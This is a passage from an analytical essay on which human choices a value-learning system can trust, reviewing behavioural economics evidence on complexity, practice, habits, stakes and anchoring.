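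Here F_A(x) is the probability that lottery A pays x or less, and EV(A) is its expected value. The integral is the average gap between the two lotteries' payoffs when they are matched in order from worst to best. The coin that pays $20 or $2 differs from a sure $10 by $10 in the good case and $8 in the bad case, an average of $9. The expected values differ by $1, so the excess dissimilarity is 8. A coin that pays $19 or $1 differs from the first coin by $1 in both cases, and their expected values also differ by $1, so the excess dissimilarity is zero.

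The features in the index account for about 31 percent of the variation in error rates across the problems that Enke and Shubatt used to build it. Some of the rest must be chance, since only about 22 people answered a typical problem, but the index probably also omits some of what makes a choice hard.

Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to about a million decisions in 11,000 problems where people chose the lottery they wanted for themselves. The best choice depends on taste, so they looked for signs of error, such as people changing their answer when they saw the same pair again. Inconsistent answers and choices of the lottery with the lower expected value were both 35 to 39 percentage points more frequent in the most complex problems than in the least complex. These signs could also appear because people choose erratically when two options are almost equally good to them, so Enke and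 Shubatt used a model based on prospect theory to estimate how close the options were. Complexity explained between 1.8 and 12.4 times as much of the variation in the signs of error as closeness did.

This comparison assumes that whatever makes it hard to compare average payouts also makes it hard to tell which lottery one prefers. Enke and Shubatt found some support for this, as people felt less certain about their choices when the index rated a problem as complex. But an inconsistent answer need not be an error, because someone may deliberately alternate between two lotteries when each has its attractions. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) also found that people gave different answers to the same pair of lotteries, but the difficulty of the task did not explain it. Inconsistency depended instead on conflicts between prominent features, such as the probabilities of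 extreme outcomes.

In the Boltzmann model, greater complexity corresponds to a lower beta. Suppose a person who is indifferent to risk chooses between a sure payment and a lottery worth $2 more to them. If the comparison is easy and beta is 1.5, they take the lottery about 95 percent of the time. If it is hard and beta is 0.2, they take it about 60 percent of the time. A learner that assumes a beta of 1.5 in both cases will infer from the 60 percent rate that the lottery is worth only 27 cents more than the sure payment, and may attribute the $1.73 difference to a dislike of risk. If the sure payment is the better option, the same error can make the person seem to like risk. Enke and Shubatt found that letting beta vary with complexity improved the fit of a standard choice model by 14 percent, more than all the features of prospect theory combined.

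### What a learner loses by trusting only simple choices

The evidence supports a limited form of premise 1, that people make fewer errors in simpler decisions. Whether a learner should therefore ignore complex decisions depends on whether the anomalies in them are mistakes or reflect what the person values. Suppose the office worker avoids pension funds that hold shares. If this caution is a mistake caused by complexity, a learner does better to ignore it and infer the worker's attitude to risk from simpler choices. If the worker really dislikes risk, a learner that ignores the caution will recommend a riskier pension than the worker wants.

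The simplest choices cannot replace the missing evidence, because they don't show how much risk people would accept. Excess dissimilarity is zero only when one lottery is at least as good as the other at every level, from the worst outcome to the best. Everyone who prefers more money to less then makes the same choice, apart from slips, whatever their attitude to risk. Learning about that attitude requires choices in which one option is better if things go well and the other is better if they go badly. These choices score as harder on Enke and Shubatt's index, so a trusted set that is informative about risk must include some choices in which people make more errors.

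The index also covers only lotteries with stated probabilities and amounts of money, so it gives no figure for everyday decisions such as choosing a canteen lunch. The experiment with social security numbers suggests that people can misjudge what even everyday goods are worth to them.

A learner could keep complex choices and assume a lower beta for them instead of discarding them. This works if complexity mainly makes people erratic. If a person takes the better lottery 60 percent of the time, the learner can still infer which one is better, but needs many more choices to be sure. Enke and Shubatt found that most of the variation in error rates across their problems reflected this kind of noise and not a consistent bias. But a lower beta allows only for random mistakes, so it will not help if complexity pushes people in the same direction every time, as Oprea believes. To tell which kind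 of mistake people are making, a learner would have to see how they choose when the same decision comes in a simple form and a complex one.

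## Familiar decisions: what practice corrects and what it leaves

Practice can make a decision easier without making it simpler, as it does for experienced motorway drivers. If practice reliably removed mistakes, a learner could trust many decisions that would otherwise be too complex to trust, including some high-stakes ones.

### How practice could correct mistakes

Repeating a decision corrects mistakes only if people learn how their choice turned out soon enough to connect the result with the choice, and then get a chance to choose differently. Losing money helps because it draws attention to the mistake.

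In a market, mistakes can become rarer even if nobody learns. A shop that keeps mispricing its stock eventually closes, so the surviving shops tend to price well. Economists have long used this argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. It gives little reason to trust private choices, because a person who makes bad choices about lunch can keep making them.

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. In his account, a beginner's choices are impulsive and partly random, and with experience they come to reflect what the person wanted all along. *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect* (Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer, 2017) mentions Plott's related idea that owning something biases the preferences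 people state away from the ones they hold. If Plott was right, practised decisions satisfy premise 1. His hypothesis also supports premise 3, because the beginner's and the expert's choices come from the same preferences. Friedrich Hayek, by contrast, thought that people work out how much they value goods partly through competition, so that their preferences do not exist independently of the market, according to *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* (Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, 2022). Choices could become steadier over time under either account, so we can't use steadiness to decide which is right.

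In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied firefighters and others who relied on it successfully. As *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* summarises them, the environment must be regular enough for observable cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, with prompt and reliable feedback. Kahneman and Klein thought that medicine and firefighting met these conditions fairly well.

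Even in such fields, experience leaves many errors uncorrected. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, concludes that biases consistently affected surgeons' decisions before, during and after operations. In an experiment on software design, *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) found that practitioners were more prone to bias than students. It suggests that the practitioners dismissed some designs too quickly because similar ones had not worked for them before. A software project can take months to fail, and can fail for many reasons, so it offers poor feedback on any single decision.

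### Card dealers and the endowment effect

The best-known evidence that practice removes a bias comes from John List's 2003 paper *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, which tested the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more highly once they own it. As Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe the study, List gave each participant at sports memorabilia conventions one of two items of similar value: a ticket stub from a famous baseball game or a certificate commemorating a player's achievement. Participants held the item for about five minutes while they filled in a survey, and then List offered to exchange it for the other one. Because he assigned the items at random, about half the participants should have received the one they liked less and swapped it, whatever their tastes.

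Among 74 ordinary collectors, 20 percent of those holding the stub and 26 percent of those holding the certificate swapped it for the other item. Among 74 professional dealers, the figures were 46 and 44 percent, statistically indistinguishable from half. Collectors with more trading experience also showed less of the effect, and List found a similar pattern among traders of collectable pins.

Perhaps people who part easily with their possessions are the ones who become dealers. But Humphrey and colleagues report that in an experiment by Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard, people who had been forced to trade showed no endowment effect in later exchanges, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. *An Endowment Effect Study in the European Union Emission Trading Market* also finds a weaker effect among more experienced traders of carbon permits, though it infers their valuations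 from past prices instead of offering them a swap.

However, people without any trading experience can swap almost as readily as dealers. Humphrey and colleagues gave students either two packets of crisps and one bottle of lemonade or one packet and two bottles, then offered to exchange one bundle for the other. Of these students, 42 percent swapped, nearly the same share as List's dealers, and a repeat of the experiment at another university produced the same figure. When students received the bundle in two instalments, only 23 percent swapped, about the same as List's collectors. This small change in procedure therefore shifted the swapping rate by almost as much as the gap between List's dealers and collectors.

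A swap rate of one half does not show that dealers chose well, since people who decided by tossing a coin would also swap half the time. List's result shows that owning an item no longer affected the dealers' choices much. This helps a learner, which might otherwise infer that most people given a ticket stub prefer ticket stubs. But the result does not establish premise 1, because choices can be free of a particular bias and still reflect the person's values only loosely.

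### Mistakes that survive practice

Professional golfers putt for a living, see the result within seconds and lose prize money when they miss. Each hole has a *par*, the number of strokes a good player should need, and finishing in one fewer is a *birdie*. Prizes depend on total strokes, so a birdie putt counts as much as a par putt. In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011), Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer nevertheless found that professionals were about two percentage points less likely to hole a birdie putt than a comparable par putt. The study used 2.5 million laser-measured putts, according to *Where There's Hope, There's Life*, an article on hope in health care. Pope and Schweitzer attributed the gap to loss aversion, arguing that golfers experience a score worse than par as a loss and try harder to avoid it.

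Lee (2026), in *Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting*, found a larger gap in 104,281 putts from the Korean tour. From ten feet, players holed 56 percent of first putts for par and 46 percent of first putts for birdie. The paper's figures are not all consistent, since its overall rate for par putts from ten feet, 46 percent, is lower than its rates for both first and second par putts from that distance. But its regression, which allows for differences in players' ability, also implies a gap of about 11 points. Part of this gap may come from information rather than loss aversion. A golfer whose first putt is for par has often just chipped the ball onto the green from close by and watched it roll, while one putting for birdie has usually hit the ball from much further away. Lee also had no data on the slope of the greens.

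The same golfers learn quickly from other kinds of feedback. From ten feet, they holed 50 percent of first putts and 79 percent of second putts, which Lee attributes to what the first putt taught them about the green. A golfer can see from one missed putt which way the ball curves, but it takes a comparison of thousands of putts to see that the same putt would have been more likely to go in if it had been for par. Practice may therefore correct errors that show up in individual results but not those that show up only in averages.

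Whether the gap is an error also depends on what golfers want. If a golfer takes pride in a round with no hole worse than par, then the golfer values par for its own sake, and extra concentration on par putts makes sense. A learner that assumed golfers were nearly rational would have to conclude that they value par this way, and would be wrong about any golfer who cared only about prize money.

Financial traders also keep some biases despite constant practice. Michael Haigh and List compared professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with students in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005). Participants had 100 units in each of nine rounds and decided how many to bet. The bet had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the stake and otherwise lost it, for an average gain of about 17 percent of the stake. Some participants saw the result of every round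 before betting again, while others set their bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

A person who bets the same amount every time loses money in two-thirds of single rounds. One win more than covers two losses, so over three rounds the person loses money only if all three bets fail, which happens about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). *Myopic loss aversion* is the tendency to judge such a series by its short-run losses, and it leads people to bet less when they see the result of every round. Both students and traders showed this pattern, but it was stronger among the traders, who bet less than the students when they saw each result and more when they saw only combined results.

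Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also describe a game in which players guessed a hidden fact from a private clue and other players' guesses. Traders from the same exchange did better in this game. Describing the payoffs as gains or losses changed how students played but not how the traders played. So experience in one market was associated with less sensitivity to one way of framing losses and more sensitivity to another.

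A trader's apparent bias can also be a sensible response to the market. The *disposition effect* is the tendency to sell investments that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen. *Propensity to sell stocks in an artificial stock market* found less of it in experienced investors than in students. But *When the disposition effect proves to be rational* (Guenther and Lordan, 2023), which reports an experiment with 193 professionals, found that the effect went in the profitable direction. If prices tend to return to an average, selling after a rise is a good idea. An observer who counted every such sale as a mistake would discard choices that experience had improved.

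The largest recent field study of practised decisions, *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), followed 4,170 American car dealerships that could choose each year between two bonus contracts from the same manufacturer. One contract paid more for each car sold but charged a higher enrolment fee. In 20 percent of cases, dealers who enrolled would have earned more under the other contract or by staying out, and these choices cost them $18,453 a year on average. Newly founded dealerships made such choices 33 percent of the time.

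Competition also reduced the rate, but the rate was still 17 percent in the most competitive quarter of the sample. The estimated effect of competition barely changed when Huffman and colleagues left out the 461 dealerships that closed, so driving bad decision-makers out of business explains little of the improvement. They conclude that competition works mainly by making the surviving firms pay closer attention.

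Some of these choices may not have been mistakes. Dealers had to choose before they knew their sales for the year, and the most common error was to take the cheaper contract when the more expensive one would have paid more. In 2018 and 2019 the expensive contract doubled both the bonuses and the fee, so a dealer who disliked risk could reasonably have preferred the cheaper one. Huffman and colleagues reply that many of the choices made sense only on implausible forecasts. To justify taking the cheaper contract, the typical dealer who lost between $50,000 and $60,000 by doing so would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27 percent. Sales fell that much in fewer than 5 percent of cases. This evidence is persuasive for the largest losses, but it doesn't show how many of the smaller ones came from caution and how many from error. Dealers also made this decision only once a year, so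 even an established firm had practised it far less than a golfer practises putting.

### Does skill carry over to new situations?

Sports-card dealers perform less well when a familiar task changes. When an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows its value, the winner of the auction is often the person who overestimated it most. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Glenn Harrison and List ran such auctions with dealers and ordinary collectors. According to Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, about 5 to 7 percent of dealers' bids were high enough to risk the curse, compared with 38 to 47 percent of collectors' bids. When one bidder was an insider who knew the exact value, the figures rose to between 26 and 32 percent for dealers and about 80 percent for collectors.

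Penalty kicks in football have given economists a more precise test of whether skill carries over. The kicker and the goalkeeper each pick a side at almost the same moment. Suppose the kicker scores 60 percent of the time if both go left, 70 percent if both go right and 90 percent if they go different ways. A kicker who goes left at random 40 percent of the time scores 78 percent of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. If the kicker goes left half the time, a goalkeeper who notices can always dive left and reduce the scoring rate to 75 percent. Game theorists call the 40 percent strategy *minimax*. When both players use minimax strategies, the kicker scores equally often on either side, and the sequence of sides contains no pattern for the goalkeeper to exploit.

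Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that professionals came close to this in 1,417 real penalties, and *Game Plan* (2020) reproduced several of his main results with 12,399 penalties. But players are not near-rational in every part of a penalty. *Stop Guessing* (2025) notes that several studies recommend aiming high, ideally for the top corners, yet players still take many low kicks in shootouts. The evidence from tennis is also mixed. *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that an early study of ten matches found serving close to the theory, but later analyses of more matches found predictable sequences among some top men and rejected the claim that every serve direction wins equally often.

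In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional footballers and students play two games in a laboratory. The first was an abstract game with the same structure as a penalty kick, and the second was a game with four options that was new to everyone. The footballers played close to minimax in both games, and the students did not. This suggested that the footballers had learned something general about being unpredictable that they could use away from the pitch.

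Steven Levitt, List and David Reiley (2010) reached the opposite conclusion in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*. They tested American professional footballers, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students, and none of the groups came close to minimax. They thought the most likely explanation was that professionals could not carry their skill from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one. John Wooders then re-examined the original Spanish data in *Does Experience Teach?* (2010). He found that the footballers who overused an option in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the second, so their overall averages looked better than their play was. The students were closer to minimax than the footballers by several of his measures. The case for general transfer is weak, given his reanalysis and the failure with four other groups.

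This result doesn't rule out the trusted-set approach, which requires a person's values to carry over to hard cases. A footballer presumably wants to win in the laboratory as well as on the pitch. But the result does mean that the learner can't enlarge the trusted set by analogy. If a change of surroundings can undo a professional's skill while the payoffs keep the same structure, then years of sensible grocery shopping are no reason to trust the same person's choice of pension. "Familiar" has to mean that the person has practised this particular decision under similar conditions.

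Being good at a task may not make people good at describing how they do it. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares where college players said they were aiming with where their serves landed on average, and with the best target for each player given how much their serves scattered. The players named targets too close to the lines, but their serves landed on average further inside the court, much nearer the estimated best target. A learner that asked these players for their strategy would get worse information than one that watched them serve.

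### Practised choices and habits

Suppose the office worker has ordered soup every day for four years. Plott's hypothesis suggests that the worker has tried the alternatives and discovered a preference for soup. Or the worker may have ordered soup in the first week because the queue was short, and kept ordering it without reconsidering. In that case, the choices would be just as stable but would reveal very little about the worker's taste.

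*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) shows how repetition could produce such a preference. In one version of the experiments, participants chose repeatedly between option A, which paid out 70 percent of the time, and option B, which paid out 50 percent. In separate rounds they chose between C, which also paid out 70 percent of the time, and D, which paid out 20 percent. C was easier to recognise as the better of its pair, so participants picked it more often than they picked A. When they then had to choose between A and C for the first time, 73 percent took C (pooled across three similar versions), although the two were equally good.

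In another version, participants met A's pair 50 times and C's pair only 30 times, and 71 percent then preferred A. The extra rounds also gave them more evidence about A, so greater certainty might explain part of this reversal. The result of a third version is harder to explain that way. Participants had chosen A and C about equally often in training, and they split evenly between them even though C paid out 76 percent of the time and A only 60 percent. Only 30 people took part in that version, so the estimate is rough. Wagner and colleagues also analyzed their own data and six earlier datasets, covering about 700 people in all. A model that combined learning from reward with a tendency to repeat past choices fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

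Their model adds one term to the Boltzmann formula:

P(a) = exp(β (Q(a) + H(a))) / Σ_b exp(β (Q(b) + H(b)))

Here Q(a) is the reward the person has learned to expect from option a, and H(a) is the strength of the habit of choosing it. H(a) moves towards 1 each time the person chooses a and towards 0 each time they choose something else. Suppose it covers a tenth of the remaining distance each time. After 20 bowls of soup in a row, H for soup is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If a sandwich is just as good but the worker has never ordered it, the worker will still choose soup 93 percent of the time at beta 3. A learner that uses the ordinary Boltzmann formula will estimate that soup is worth 0.88 units more than the sandwich, when the true difference is zero. The error grows with more soup lunches, because each bowl raises H further.

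The worker in this example never learns that the sandwich is as good. Participants in most of Wagner and colleagues' new experiments saw what the rejected option would have paid but still showed the bias. They also placed a higher value on the options they had chosen more often and felt more certain of that value, so asking people how much they like something may not reveal the problem.

Researchers disagree about how much of everyday behaviour is habit in the strict sense. The usual test is to train people to earn a reward, make the reward worthless and see whether they keep working for it. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who had trained for longer on a phone app were less responsive to the reward's loss of value, but several earlier attempts to produce this result had failed. More engaged participants were more likely to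 stop, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some supposed habits are not habits, because participants still wanted the reward that the experimenters thought they had made worthless.

That objection also applies to a learner trying to work out whether the worker orders soup out of habit. The test for habit works only if the experimenter knows what the person wants, which is what the learner is trying to discover. Repeating a remembered choice can also look like habit. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* points out that someone who faces much the same decision as last week may remember the earlier choice and repeat it to save effort. If the canteen doubled the price of soup and the worker kept ordering it, the reason could be habit, a remembered decision or a love of soup. Indices of consistency,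 which measure how well a person's choices fit together, would not distinguish between these, because habitual choices can be perfectly consistent.

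## Low-stakes decisions: less pressure, less attention

The office worker's soup is cheap as well as familiar, and its low price could make the choice either a better or a worse guide to the worker's preferences. A bad lunch wastes a few dollars and makes for a dull half-hour, so the worker has no reason to panic or grab the safest thing on the menu, and the choice should reflect what the worker likes. But the worker also has no reason to think about it, and may just take the dish nearest the till.

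Low stakes may remove fear and pressure, but they probably don't remove temptation, though people who argue that low-stakes choices are calm sometimes claim they do. A doughnut is tempting partly because no single doughnut does noticeable harm, and its pleasure comes before its harm, however small that harm is.

### When thinking is worth its cost

Economists have a standard argument that people take less care over low-stakes decisions. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, describe a version that Smith and Walker put forward in 1993. They argued that thinking takes effort, so people do more of it, and decide better, when they have more to gain or lose. *Rational inattention* means ignoring information when the effort of using it would outweigh the benefit.

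Suppose the worker picks the better of two dishes 60 percent of the time at a glance and 90 percent of the time after five minutes' thought. If the better dish is worth D dollars more to the worker, thinking gains the worker 0.3 × D on average. If those five minutes are worth $1.50, thinking is worthwhile only when D is more than $5. When the dishes differ in value by $1, the worker sensibly glances at the menu and chooses wrongly 40 percent of the time. For two pension funds that differ in value by $20,000, the same improvement in accuracy would be worth $6,000, so the worker could sensibly spend days on the choice.

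A worker who doesn't pay attention when choosing lunch loses about a dollar, but the mistake can cost far more if a system learning the worker's values treats it as one of them and applies it to the worker's pension.

The Boltzmann formula builds in the same idea. If beta is fixed, multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect as multiplying beta by 100. Someone who picks the better of two options 51 percent of the time at low stakes would pick it 98 percent of the time at stakes 100 times higher. A learner that uses one beta for everything therefore assumes that people are most reliable in their biggest decisions. To trust choices about lunch more than choices about pensions, it needs a beta that falls faster than the rewards grow.

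### Multiplying the stakes by a hundred

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how much people improve when the stakes rise. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different kind for a possible bonus. The bonus was about $1.30 in some sessions and about $130 in others, more than the median student earned in a month.

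Two questions came from the *cognitive reflection test*, in which the obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, then the ball costs 5 shillings, not the 10 that first comes to mind. Other questions tested whether students took account of how rare a disease is. If 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 percent of healthy women, then a woman who tests positive has only about an 8 percent chance of having cancer. Most people's answers are far too high. A third task asked students which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "even numbers are green on the other side". Enke and colleagues gave the disease and card problems in both an abstract form and a more intuitive one. The intuitive disease problem used counts of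 people, and the intuitive card problem used a bar's minimum drinking age.

| Problem | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Rare disease, abstract | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Rare disease, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the improvement on the cognitive reflection test was statistically significant. The students tried harder for the large bonus, taking 39 percent longer to answer, but an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of these problems require looking at them in the right way, and that effort alone isn't enough for that. A student can check the bat-and-ball answer by adding two prices, but someone who has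 never learned to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease may think for a long time without finding the answer.

These results count against the simplest version of rational inattention, in which people make mistakes because they have not bothered to think. The results also surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to forecast them, and on average they expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the small bonus and another quarter with the large one.

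To judge whether a learner can trust lunch choices, the more relevant comparison is between a small bonus and none. Across the problems in the table, students were 3.4 points less accurate without a bonus. Part of this small gap may be due to order, because the unpaid questions always came first. The students were not noticeably careless without the money, but they were sitting in a laboratory with little else to do, while someone in a canteen queue may be talking to a colleague or reading a message.

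### The errors that money does reduce

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied what participants could earn. The most common result was no change in average performance, but higher pay often helped in tasks where concentration was enough to do well. In one memory experiment, people heard eight digits, each paired with a noun, and then had to recall the noun for each digit. They recalled 55 percent of the nouns worth five cents and 18 percent of those worth one cent.

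Larger payments also often made people's answers less scattered without changing the average. In one study of how people value goods, higher stakes halved the standard deviation, a measure of spread, but did not change the average valuation. A learner that sees only the low-stakes answers needs four times as many to estimate the average equally well. The worker buys thousands of lunches, which is enough to make up for the scatter, but more lunches will not correct a bias in the average.

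Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which raising the stakes eliminated a violation of rational choice that a well-specified psychological theory had predicted. Practice often improved performance more than higher pay did. They guess that one session of experience helps about as much as doubling or tripling the payments, and they cite studies in which it helped as much as a twentyfold or hundredfold increase. This suggests that familiarity is a better reason to trust a choice than the size of the stakes.

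Experiments may underestimate the effect of high stakes outside the laboratory. As Camerer and Hogarth point out, a participant has only an hour or two and the skills they arrived with, while someone facing a large decision in life can take a class or ask for advice. The worker could pay an adviser to compare pension funds, which nobody does when choosing soup. But people don't always use these opportunities. At the four companies that changed their enrolment default, the default still determined what many employees did, even though a great deal of money was at stake.

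### When large rewards make people worse

Fear and pressure can spoil performance when the reward is large enough. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) tested this in experiments in India and the United States, reported in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*. In India, 87 residents of a rural town each played six games of skill, such as fitting nine metal pieces into a frame or throwing balls at a target. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the player's group. Average spending in rural India was 495 rupees per person a month, so a player in the 400-rupee group who did very well at all six games would have earned about half a year's spending.

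In the 2005 version of the paper, the group playing for small prizes won 35 percent of the money available, the group playing for medium prizes won 37 percent, and the group playing for the largest prizes won only 20 percent. In the metal puzzle, 25 percent of those playing for the smallest prizes reached the top level, but nobody playing for the largest prizes did. The drop was clearer in some games than in others, and each group had only about 29 people.

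A second experiment, with 24 students at MIT, tested effort and thought separately. The students pressed two keys alternately as fast as they could, and searched grids of numbers for two that added up to 10. When Ariely and colleagues raised the maximum payment for each task from $30 to $300, the students got better at pressing keys and worse at finding the numbers. In a third experiment, the pressure came from an audience instead of money. Students in Chicago solved 1.16 anagrams a minute in private and 0.67 in front of the group, for the same pay.

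Large rewards can also worsen decisions by making people try too hard. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which participants predicted which students had won honours and had a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and were right 66 percent of the time. Those paid ten cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment and were right 63 percent of the time.

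This evidence gives some support to the view that people choose better when the stakes are low, but it does not extend to everyday purchases. In India, multiplying the prizes by ten made no overall difference, and performance dropped only when they rose tenfold again, to a level far above what is at stake in buying a canteen lunch or a new pair of shoes. The games also measured skill under pressure, not judgment about what one wants. Someone choosing a pension fund at home has weeks to decide and no audience, so a bad choice may have nothing to do with choking under pressure.

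### Fairness and boredom

People may behave differently as the stakes rise even if they were not making mistakes before. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran this game in Indian villages for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). They designed the game to encourage low offers, because otherwise too few would have occurred to test how people respond to them. People rejected only one of 24 offers when the sum was largest, roughly a year's income, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a short summary of the study. When the sum was about a month's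 income, they rejected more than a quarter of the offers.

In an earlier experiment in Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth found a gentler decline. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that the rejection rate for offers of less than half fell from 25.6 to 13.6 percent when the sum rose from about 2.5 hours' wages to 62.5. The difference appeared only after people had played several rounds.

If rejecting free money is a mistake, these results are an exception to Camerer and Hogarth's generalisation, because high stakes nearly eliminated such rejections. But people with stable values might behave this way too. Suppose someone dislikes accepting an unfair split as much as losing $5. This person would refuse $2 out of $10 but accept $80 out of $400, and both choices would be right by their own values. In the Slovak experiment, people rejected low offers more often than equal or generous ones, which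 suggests they were mostly objecting to unfairness and not just making random mistakes.

Low stakes can reveal a real value without showing how much it weighs against money. A learner that saw only the $10 game could conclude that this person's dislike of unfairness was worth more than $2, but could not tell whether it was worth $5 or $500. If it assumed $500, it would wrongly expect the person to refuse the $80.

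People's willingness to share changes less with the stakes than their willingness to reject. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. Higher stakes had almost no effect on the share that people offered in ultimatum games (0.02 standard deviations). In dictator games, where the other person cannot refuse, the share fell by 0.14 standard deviations, a small but real drop, and it fell further in studies with a larger gap between the stakes. The dictator game is the better guide to generosity, because fear of rejection may explain why ultimatum offers hold up.

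Boredom is another motive when little is at stake. In one type of experiment Camerer and Hogarth describe, participants bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on 60 percent of the time at random, always betting on red wins 60 percent of the bets. Many people instead bet on red about 60 percent of the time, which wins only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). They bet on red more often when the payments rise. Some may misunderstand the odds at first, but others may find it tedious to make the same bet hundreds of times and be happy to give up a few cents for variety.

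The worker might order a sandwich every Friday for the same reason. A learner that treats the sandwich as a mistake will infer too low a beta and miss that the worker likes variety.

### Bids for ordinary goods

The best-known evidence against trusting everyday choices concerns *anchoring*, the tendency of people's answers to shift towards an irrelevant number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students about six goods, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that could commit them to a real purchase.

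Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the others, depending on the good. The 20 percent of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20 percent with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly everyone, whatever their digits, offered more for the better of two wines. The paper's title refers to this combination of arbitrary amounts and a sensible ranking.

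Later experiments mostly found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found very little anchoring with common goods and none with lotteries. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) reproduced the effect among Swedish students, though it was smaller in those who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Enke and colleagues describe the evidence on valuations as mixed.

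Anchoring is much more robust when people estimate facts than when they value goods. In the Nairobi experiment, students saw a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They then estimated a quantity such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Those who saw the high number gave answers about 30 higher on average, and a bonus of $130 did not reduce the gap. The difference may arise because people have some idea of what they like and what things cost, but few have any idea how far away Jupiter is.

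The original goods are also an imperfect test of simple, familiar and cheap choices. Their average retail price was about $70, and few students would have bought a cordless keyboard often enough to know what one was worth to them. The worker in the canteen knows the price of soup and has eaten it hundreds of times. The worker also only has to choose between soup and a sandwich, which is easier than naming the highest price they would pay.

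Even a weak anchoring effect matters for what a learner does next, because anchoring distorts the dollar values people assign to options more than how they rank them. Money is one of the few things lunches and pensions have in common, so it is a natural way to relate choices about one to choices about the other. If the worker picks soup over a sandwich at the same price, the learner can be fairly confident that the worker prefers the soup. But if the learner estimates how much more the soup is worth to the worker in dollars, it relies on the kind of judgment that was most arbitrary in the original experiment.

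### Whether to require low stakes

On this evidence, low stakes are a poor reason to trust a choice. They protect people from choking under pressure, but so do the moderate stakes of most decisions, and low stakes allow more lapses of attention and more scattered answers. A learner should worry most about the errors that many people make in the same direction because they don't know how to think about a problem. Stakes hardly affect these errors, and people make them whether they stand to gain $130 or nothing.

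Requiring low stakes would also discard motorway driving and most evidence of how people weigh money against fairness. The learner could instead exclude only choices made under acute pressure, such as those with an audience, a tight deadline or a sum very large compared with the person's income. An observer can check all of these without knowing what the person values.

Low-stakes choices do have one indirect advantage, because people can easily experiment with them. The worker can try the sandwich today and go back to soup tomorrow, but can't try out a second retirement. This doesn't help if the worker has only ever tried the soup, so the learner should check whether the person has tried the alternatives, not how low the stakes are.

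## How to tell which choices to trust without knowing the person's values

An observer can check whether the office worker has ever tried the sandwich or has to choose lunch in a hurry. These signs are useful only if they tend to accompany mistakes, and checking that requires a way to recognise mistakes. Bernheim (2016) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the usual definition of a mistake is circular. Economists call a choice mistaken when it conflicts with the person's true preferences, but they infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistaken. A learner that knows neither the worker's values nor the worker's mistakes therefore cannot use one to work out the other.

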